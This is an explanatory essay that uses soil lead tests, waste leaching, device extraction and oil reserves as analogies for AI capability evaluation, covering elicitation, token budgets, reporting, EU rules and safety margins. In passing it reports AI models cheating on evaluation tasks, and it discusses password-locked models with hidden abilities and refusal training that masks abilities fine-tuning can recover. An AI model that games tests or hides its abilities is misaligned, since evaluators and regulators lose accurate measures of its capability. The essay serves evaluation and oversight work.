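Adding phosphate to contaminated soil can turn lead into pyromorphite, a mineral that barely dissolves in the gut. The total amount of lead stays the same, but a child should absorb less of it, a reduction that Method 1340 can fail to detect.

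*Using phosphate amendments to reduce bioaccessible Pb in contaminated soils* (Mayer, Basta and Scheckel, 2022) cites a study in which the assay showed no reduction in bioaccessible lead after treatment, while young pigs showed a 71% reduction in bioavailable lead. If a soil's relative bioavailability (RBA) were 60% before treatment, the RBA predicted from the assay would still be 60% afterward, but a 71% reduction would lower the true RBA to about 17%.

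The 71% may not be typical. Deshommes and colleagues list pig tests of soil from Joplin, Missouri, in which treatment lowered RBA by about a third, from 59–67% to 38–45%, which is still a large benefit for a test to miss completely.

Mayer and colleagues also combined the results of many laboratory studies. Treatment lowered bioaccessible lead by an average of 8% in studies that used Method 1340 and by roughly 25% in studies that used other simulated-digestion tests. The studies covered different soils and treatments, so the choice of test may not explain the whole difference. But in several experiments, researchers measured larger reductions when they raised the pH of the extraction liquid from 1.5 to between 2 and 2.5, which suggests that the usual liquid is too acidic to show the benefit.

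The test can also change what it measures. *Predictive Capabilities of in Vitro Assays for Estimating Pb Relative Bioavailability* (2016) found that extraction affected the chemical form of the lead in phosphate-treated soil, and that different assays gave different results.

EPA's *Phosphate Amendment Fact Sheet* (2015) therefore recommended animal tests for these soils. EPA's *Soil Bioavailability at Superfund Sites*, its index of current guidance, recommends a mouse test where treatment makes Method 1340 unsuitable. The agency still uses Method 1340 for ordinary soils. Tests on the 19 samples showed that the method worked for lead from mines and smelters, but phosphate treatment changed the relationship those tests had established.

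### Metals leaching from waste

EPA uses the Toxicity Characteristic Leaching Procedure (TCLP) to decide whether a waste is hazardous. The test simulates conditions where industrial waste is buried among household rubbish. The laboratory breaks a solid waste into pieces smaller than 9.5 millimetres, adds 20 times its weight of dilute acetic acid, tumbles the mixture for about 18 hours and measures what has dissolved. The waste is hazardous if the liquid contains 5 milligrams or more of lead per litre.

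Knowing the total can make this test unnecessary. If a waste contains C milligrams of lead per kilogram and all of it dissolves, one kilogram releases C milligrams into 20 litres. The concentration in the liquid can therefore never exceed

C / 20 milligrams per litre

A waste with 80 milligrams of lead per kilogram can't produce more than 4 milligrams per litre in the test, so it is below the limit and doesn't need testing. The Montana soil could produce up to 255 milligrams per litre, so a laboratory would have to run the test to find out whether it exceeds the limit.

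The figure of 20 comes from the test, which uses 20 litres of liquid for each kilogram of waste, but a landfill may contain much less liquid. At 2 litres per kilogram, the 80 milligrams of lead could reach a concentration of 40 milligrams per litre. The total still limits how much lead can escape, but the concentration also depends on the amount of liquid.

The choice of liquid also affects how much is extracted. In *Toxicity Characteristic Leaching Procedure Fails to Extract Oxoanion-Forming Elements*, Hooper and colleagues (1998) compared TCLP with liquid from real municipal landfills. The landfill liquid extracted elements such as arsenic and antimony that the test largely missed. The test's acetic acid dissolves lead well, but these elements often leach more easily into the less acidic, oxygen-poor liquid of an older landfill.

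This mistake is more dangerous than the one with phosphate-treated soil. Method 1340 overstated the hazard of treated soil, which could lead to an unnecessary clean-up, whereas a waste can pass TCLP and later release arsenic into groundwater.

### Chemicals from medical devices and drug packaging

Plastic tubing, implants and drug containers can release small amounts of chemicals into a patient or a medicine. Toxicologists distinguish extractables, which come out under laboratory conditions, from leachables, which come out in normal use. ISO 10993-18, an international standard for medical devices, covers several kinds of extraction:

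- Simulated-use extraction imitates how patients or doctors use the device.
- Exaggerated extraction uses harsher conditions, such as a higher temperature or a longer time, to release more than normal use would.
- Exhaustive extraction repeats the process with fresh solvent until little more comes out.

Chemists commonly stop an exhaustive extraction when the latest step yields less than 10% of the first step's yield. If successive steps yield 100, 30 and 9 milligrams, they stop with a total of 139 milligrams. If each later step would have yielded 30% of the one before, only about 4 milligrams remain. But if the steps would yield 100, 9, 9, 9 and so on, they stop after the second step, however long the material would keep releasing chemicals.

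The rule also applies only to the solvent used. A plastic that has nothing left to release into water may still release a lot into alcohol, so chemists usually try several kinds of solvent.

The choice among the three methods depends partly on how long the patient will be exposed. A long-term implant generally needs exhaustive extraction, because the patient may be exposed over many years to whatever comes out. Simulated use gives a more realistic estimate of exposure from a tube that a patient needs for an hour. The international medicines guideline ICH Q3E, published in draft in 2025, uses extraction studies to identify chemicals that might reach the drug, and then leachables studies to find which ones do. Leachables studies are necessary partly because a leachable can react with the medicine and form a chemical that was never in the packaging.

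### Oil in the ground and oil worth producing

Geologists estimate the oil in a field from the volume of rock, the share of the rock that is pore space and the share of the pore space that contains oil. They then correct for how much the oil shrinks on its way to the surface. For example, 100 million cubic metres of rock with 20% pore space, three-quarters of it filled with oil, contain 15 million cubic metres of oil underground. If oil shrinks by a fifth on the way up, the oil in place is 12 million cubic metres, measured at surface conditions.

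Most of the oil in a field will usually stay underground. The Petroleum Resources Management System, an industry classification led by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, counts oil as reserves only if it is in a known field and a defined project can recover it commercially. Oil that a company could recover but can't yet produce commercially is a contingent resource.

Reserves can therefore change without any change in the rock. Suppose ordinary wells will recover 3.6 million cubic metres of oil from this field, and injecting steam would recover another 1.8 million at a cost of $70 a barrel. With oil at $50, the extra oil is at best a contingent resource. If the price rises to $90 and the company commits to the project, the extra oil can count as reserves. A cheaper way of making steam could have the same effect.

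Engineers also report their uncertainty about how much a project will recover:

| Estimate | Amount (million cubic metres) | Chance of recovering at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| P90 | 2.4 | 90% |
| P50 | 3.6 | 50% |
| P10 | 5.4 | 10% |

P90 is the low estimate and P10 the high one. A bank lending against the field will care most about P90, while an engineer sizing a pipeline for it will also look at P10. Neither estimate is a strict limit. If the probabilities are right, one field in ten will produce more than its P10 estimate.

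### The same steps in an AI test

All four fields distinguish a total, a test and a real outcome. An AI evaluation has counterparts for the last two.

| Field | Total | Test or estimate | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | Lead after acid digestion | Lead dissolved in stomach acid | Lead that a child absorbs |
| Waste | Metal after acid digestion | Metal in dilute acetic acid | Metal in landfill liquid |
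| Devices and packaging | Approximated by exhaustive extraction | Simulated-use extraction | Chemicals that reach a patient |
| Petroleum | Estimated oil in place | Recovery from a defined project | Oil produced |
| AI | No measurement | Score under a stated procedure | What a user or attacker obtains |

The easiest practice for AI evaluators to copy is naming the extraction conditions. The Montana soil's lead figure of 3,440 milligrams per kilogram is reported with the liquid used to extract it, because a different liquid would give a different number. An AI score depends just as much on the harness, token budget and number of attempts.

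Soil laboratories also check their procedure by testing a control soil with every batch of up to 20 samples. For the Montana soil, EPA accepts an IVBA between 60.7% and 74.2%. An AI evaluator could similarly run an older model with a well-measured score alongside each new one. If the older model's score fell by 20 points, the evaluator would suspect the harness or the grader before attributing a low score to the new model. An open-weight model suits this best, because companies can change or withdraw models they host.

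Laboratories also add a known amount of lead and check that they recover it. Password-locked models provide a similar check on elicitation, since the researchers know which ability they have hidden. But in Method 1340, the laboratory adds the lead to liquid after filtering out the soil, or to liquid that never contained soil. Recovering this lead shows that the instruments can measure dissolved lead, but not that the acid can free lead from rock. A locked model is a better check, even if its lock is shallow, because the evaluator has to elicit the hidden ability.

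### Checking a cheap test against the real outcome

EPA trusted its assay because it could compare the assay's results with results from pigs for the same 19 materials. Most AI benchmarks have not been compared with results from real use in this way. In biology, written tests suggested that AI would help novices much more than the laboratory trial found it did.

Software evaluation comes closer to having a line like EPA's. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the pull requests that passed the tests, so a buyer could take a test score of 60% to mean that about 30% of the work is ready to merge. But this conversion is based on five models and a few projects, and it may not hold for newer models.

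EPA advises confirming the assay with animals before using it on new kinds of soil, including treated soils. Phosphate treatment lowered the lead that pigs absorbed, but the assay showed no change. Safeguards are the closest AI equivalent, because they aim to reduce what a model outputs without necessarily removing the underlying capability. They can cause the opposite error, making a test overstate how much capability has been reduced. For example, refusal training lowered gpt-oss's score on a dangerous biology test to zero, although fine-tuning could still bring out the ability.

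When a new safeguard is added, evaluators should therefore compare scores again with the outcome it is meant to prevent. A new training method or harness can also change how scores relate to useful work. Repeating a full laboratory trial or a large review by maintainers for every release would be impractical, because leading models change every few months. Evaluators could reserve these studies for changes that are likely to alter the relationship between scores and outcomes, though such changes are harder to identify than the addition of phosphate to a field.

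### No total to divide by 20

The TCLP rule can clear a waste without an extraction because acid can't extract more lead than the waste contains. AI evaluators have no equivalent total for a model, because they can't measure how much hacking ability it has directly from its weights.

Even a perfect inventory of a model's knowledge wouldn't limit what an attacker can get out of it in the way that the total lead in soil limits how much can be released. An attacker can add tools, documents and further training, so the abilities he gets out may include some that he put in. Soil chemistry has only a weak version of this problem. Stomach acid may change lead from one form to another, but it can't release 10 milligrams of lead from one gram of the Montana soil, which contains less than that.

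Exhaustive extraction is the closest substitute for the missing total, and elicitation teams follow a similar rule when they stop once further work brings little improvement. The rule has the same weakness in both fields. A team whose prompts have stopped improving results has learned little about what fine-tuning would do, just as a chemist who has extracted everything water will dissolve doesn't know what alcohol would dissolve.

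### Methods that improve after release

Soil tests imitate the acid in a child's stomach, which stays about the same from year to year, but a model's users may get a better harness next year. Petroleum assessment is the best guide for handling such changes because engineers expect techniques and prices to change and date their estimates. Cheaper tokens increase the capability an attacker can afford to extract, much as a higher oil price increases reserves.

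An evaluator could use the petroleum engineers' three estimates to describe how much capability a particular actor might extract from a model. If a model solves 46% of a set of hacking tasks today, the evaluator might give a 90% chance that a skilled team with $10,000 will raise that to at least 48% within a year, a 50% chance of at least 55% and a 10% chance of at least 70%. A buyer who needs a dependable minimum would use the 48% figure, while someone assessing hazard would focus more on the 70% figure.

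These numbers would depend partly on judgement, and their accuracy would be unknown at first. Oil companies eventually learn how much their fields produce, so they can check whether their P90 estimates were too optimistic. AI evaluators could build a similar record by retesting old models with newer methods. They would need to retest many models, because one result above a P10 estimate doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

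Oil also runs out as people extract it, whereas a jailbreak or a fine-tuned set of open weights can spread to thousands of people without being depleted. Evaluators estimating usable AI capability therefore have to consider both whether one team could find a successful method and how many people could copy it.

### Attackers choose the solvent

The Toxicity Characteristic Leaching Procedure (TCLP) missed arsenic because conditions in real landfills differed from those in the test. Nobody chooses the liquid in a landfill to release the most toxic material, but an attacker can try different methods on a model until he finds the one that extracts the most. Testing a model under average conditions would therefore badly understate what an attacker can get from it.

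Exaggerated extraction helps only partly. Using a hotter solvent and a longer soak provides a safety margin for small differences in how patients use a device. Giving an AI system a larger token budget and more attempts provides a similar margin against attackers who use the evaluator's methods, but not against those who use a method the evaluator never tried.

The soil and waste methods therefore suit tests of an AI system's usefulness better than tests of its hazards. A company's refund requests, like the conditions in children's stomachs, vary within a range that an evaluator can sample, and nobody is looking for conditions that would make the test result wrong. In a hazard test, someone misusing the system may look for such conditions, so the evaluator has to search for the method that elicits the most capability.

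## Reporting a result and judging someone else's

A reader who sees only a final score can't tell how hard the evaluator looked for a method that works. A useful report gives enough detail for another team to repeat the test, or at least work out which changes might alter the result. The table lists what to include, with example entries from an imaginary test of agents that repair databases.

| What to state | Example | What it lets a reader judge |
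|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Version of 3 March, high reasoning effort, public service with refusal training | Whether the score describes the product or an unrestricted model |
| Tasks and exclusions | 42 drawn at random from 310, minus two whose grader rejected a correct solution | Whether the sample fits the claim |
| Attempts and metric | Three attempts at each task, with pass@1 and pass^3 | Whether the user needs a verifier |
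| Token budget | 2 million per attempt, which 14% of attempts used up | Whether more tokens might help |
| Harness | Name, version, tools and method of shortening long histories | Whether other software might do better |
| Elicitation effort | 60 hours, 11 prompts, all developed on separate tasks | Which attackers or users the result covers |
| Invalid runs | Connection errors rerun, cheating counted as failure, refusals listed separately | How far the scoring rules moved the result |
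| Uncertainty | 95% interval that treats tasks, not attempts, as the sample | Whether a difference could be luck |

Even a stated number can be ambiguous. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the tested model reads and writes towards its token budget, but not the tokens used by a second model that grades the answers. An evaluator who counts only what the model writes could report a much smaller figure for the same run.

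The evaluator should choose the rules for invalid runs before she sees the scores. If a rule greatly changes the result, she can report it both ways. METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon was 11 hours or over 270 depending on how cheating was treated. Some details of a hazard test could help an attacker, so she may have to give the full report to a regulator and publish a summary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

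### How often academic papers leave the settings out

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited academic papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They released the audit in May 2026 and revised it in September. It had three main steps:

1. They searched a database of publications from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. A language model read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task.
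2. They took the most capable model in each paper and looked up its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.
3. They subtracted this from the score of the best model available to the public when the authors ran their test. If a paper gave no test date, they assumed 180 days before publication.

The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The leading models gained about 12.5 points a year over most of this period, so the gap equals roughly ten months of progress. The gap also grew by about 4 points a year.

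The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. Researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully, so the gap could well be larger in the other papers. Raising the assumed delay from zero to a year lowered the overall median from 14.84 points to 3.83. Many papers also identify the model only as "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Guessing the version from the date instead lowers the median to about 9 points.

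Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and few of these described the test completely.

| Setting | Share of full texts that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that offer it | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

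Despite this, they estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general instead of the models tested.

Reporting a result as a finding about "AI", without naming the model, tools and date, is more misleading when the result is negative. If a model passed a medical exam in 2024, the best models of 2026 can probably pass it too, but a failure from 2024 may have been out of date within months. A reader who finds "AI fails at diagnosis" in an abstract should therefore read it as something like "GPT-4o mini, with no tools, failed at diagnosis in 2024". If the paper doesn't give those details, it is weak evidence about any current system.

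The audit doesn't show that the negative findings were wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests. They also didn't find clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, and its interval included zero.

The three core items in a proposed 13-item checklist for authors are the exact model version, the level of capability that the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. Most papers could report these in about two sentences, which would prevent the most common misreading. Reports of agent tests need more detail, because these three items wouldn't show that an agent ran out of tokens.

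### What official texts require or advise

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice sets out one way to do so, and its Appendix 3 details the required evaluations, according to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) calls the code "a voluntary tool". According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act, but it may choose to comply in another way.

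Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". At a minimum, they have to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They also have to "match the expected use context", for example by giving the model similar tools. The same evaluation programme therefore has to cover both what an attacker could extract from the model and how it will normally run.

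Other parts of the chapter deal with problems that can lower a score:

- Evaluation teams get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model.
- They get enough time, and the chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most methods.
- They get engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable.
- The company sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model that covers the tasks, scoring and elicitation, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
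- It updates that report if new tools, more computing power at run time or better evaluation methods undermine its conclusions.

"State-of-the-art" is a sensible standard for methods that change every few months, but it doesn't set a token budget, so two companies could both claim to meet it with very different budgets. Five samples are also too few to check for cheating. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random transcripts would include no cheating 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should do so for high-stakes results.

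American guidance is less demanding, and adoption is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of "preliminary best practices for evaluating language models and AI agent systems". The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The international best-practice document from NAAIMES excludes interpretation of results, so it helps people running evaluations more than people reading them.

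These tests help show whether a model has reached the thresholds set in developers' own frameworks. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording of the cybersecurity thresholds in July 2026. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's High level can apply to a model capable of "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cybersecurity threshold.

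An evaluator can test OpenAI's condition fairly directly by giving agents such targets. Google DeepMind's condition also requires an estimate of how much harm would happen without the model. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues note that outsiders often can't check either judgement because companies rely on private tests.

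Published disclosures cover some of what the European code specifies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the code's elicitation rules. It records practices including flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is informative about safeguards because it reports biology tests with refusals scored both ways and includes results from a helpful-only version. But most of the published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit, and a reader can't judge whether elicitation was state-of-the-art without knowing when the evaluator stopped the agent.

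### Acting before the threshold

Because any test can miss some capability, a developer may take precautions before a model's score reaches the level considered dangerous. The European code requires such a safety margin, which has to allow for "under-elicitation of model evaluations", improvements after the test and safeguards that fail. The developer has to explain its margin to the AI Office, but the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

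One way to choose a size is to estimate each source of error as a ratio and multiply. Suppose a developer considers a 50% time horizon of 24 hours dangerous:

1. It tests every three months. If horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated in January 2026, the horizon could grow by a factor of 1.6 before the next test.
2. Its measurement could be too low by chance. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of METR's interval was 2.3 times the estimate.
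3. Its elicitation team's recent progress suggests that outsiders might raise the horizon by another factor of 1.5.

Together these make a factor of about 5.5, so the developer would act when the measured horizon reached 4.3 hours. At the same rate of growth, that is nearly 11 months before it would reach 24 hours. The calculation is cautious because it assumes the measurement is at the low end of its range and outsiders achieve the full gain.

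With a wide margin, the developer may spend most of those 11 months restricting a model that was safe to release, and the restrictions may affect customers who defend computer systems. If the margin is so wide that every new model falls inside it, crossing the line no longer helps the developer tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Anterola and colleagues also argue that when one company adopts weaker trigger conditions, competition pushes others to match it, so they call for a common minimum.

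Better tests justify a narrower margin. If the developer added enough long tasks to reduce the second factor from 2.3 to 1.4, it could wait until the measured horizon reached about 7 hours, roughly three months later.

A margin is also a poor substitute for elicitation that the developer could do now. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, a developer who tested only at 2.5 million tokens would need a sevenfold margin to allow for the gains at 50 million. But testing at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 per attempt.

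UK AISI cites figures suggesting that elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. These figures are a reason to worry about large gaps, but they are too old and too general to justify a twentyfold margin for a particular model. A developer can best defend a margin based on recent elicitation gains from its own model, measured on tasks similar to the dangerous ones.

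### Auditing a claim that a model cannot do something

Suppose a report says that a model cannot do a certain class of task. The evaluator gave the model 40 tasks, with three attempts at each, 2 million tokens per attempt and a default harness. The model never succeeded.

If the 40 tasks are a random sample, and three attempts would reveal any task the model can solve, the bound for zero successes applies with n = 40:

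1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%

At 95% confidence, at most about 7% of such tasks are solvable under these settings. This bound uses the 40 tasks as n, because three attempts at one task provide little evidence about other tasks. Using all 120 attempts would give 2.5%. Similar tasks also weaken the result. If the 40 tasks were five variants of each of eight problems, the bound could be as high as 31%.

The model may also fail all three attempts at a task that it solves only occasionally. Suppose it can solve a share s of the tasks, each with probability p per attempt. The chance that at least one of three attempts at such a task succeeds is d = 1 − (1 − p)³. The chance of a success on a randomly chosen task is then s × d, which is at most 7.2%, so s is at most 7.2% divided by d.

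| Success rate per attempt on solvable tasks | Chance that three attempts reveal one | Upper bound on the share of solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 7% |
| 50% | 88% | 8% |
| 20% | 49% | 15% |
| 10% | 27% | 27% |
| 5% | 14% | 51% |
| 2% | 6% | No limit |

In the last row, the model could solve each task about once in 50 attempts and still have a 9% chance of failing all 120. This possibility matters mainly if an attacker can make hundreds of attempts.

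Whether 2 million tokens is a small budget depends on the task. It is about 30 times the usual budget for questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but far too little for a long network attack, since no model finished AISI's simulated attack with fewer than 30 million. It is also unclear whether the default harness was adequate, because the report describes no attempt to improve it.

The evaluator could defend a narrower claim: "This version of the model, with its public safeguards, solved none of 40 randomly chosen tasks in three attempts each, using a default harness and at most 2 million tokens per attempt. We did not try larger budgets, other harnesses or fine-tuning."

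Before paying for another run, she should put a known correct solution to each task through the grader. If the grader rejects them, the zero says nothing about the model. She should then read all 120 transcripts, which will suggest what to change:

- If the agent was still making progress when its tokens ran out, raise the budget.
- If it stopped early or misused its tools, change the prompt or the harness.
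- If it refused, test a helpful-only model.
- If it made sensible attempts and got stuck, try fine-tuning on good demonstrations.

Adding 300 tasks under the same settings would use up to 1.8 billion tokens. If the model failed them all, the upper bound on its success rate would fall from 7% to 0.9%, but the result would still apply only to a default harness and a small token budget.

Unless the transcripts suggest otherwise, she would do better to spend the money on three attempts at each of ten original tasks, with an improved harness and 50 million tokens per attempt. At AISI's average cost, the maximum of 1.5 billion tokens would cost about $300. She should develop the harness on the other 30 tasks and choose the ten that take people the least time, because a single success without cheating would disprove "cannot". She would then need a random sample to find out how often the model succeeds.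 If it failed all ten, she couldn't calculate an upper bound on its success rate for the whole class, because she hadn't chosen the tasks at random. But failure on the easiest tasks with a much stronger setup would be better evidence of a real limit than the original 120 failures.
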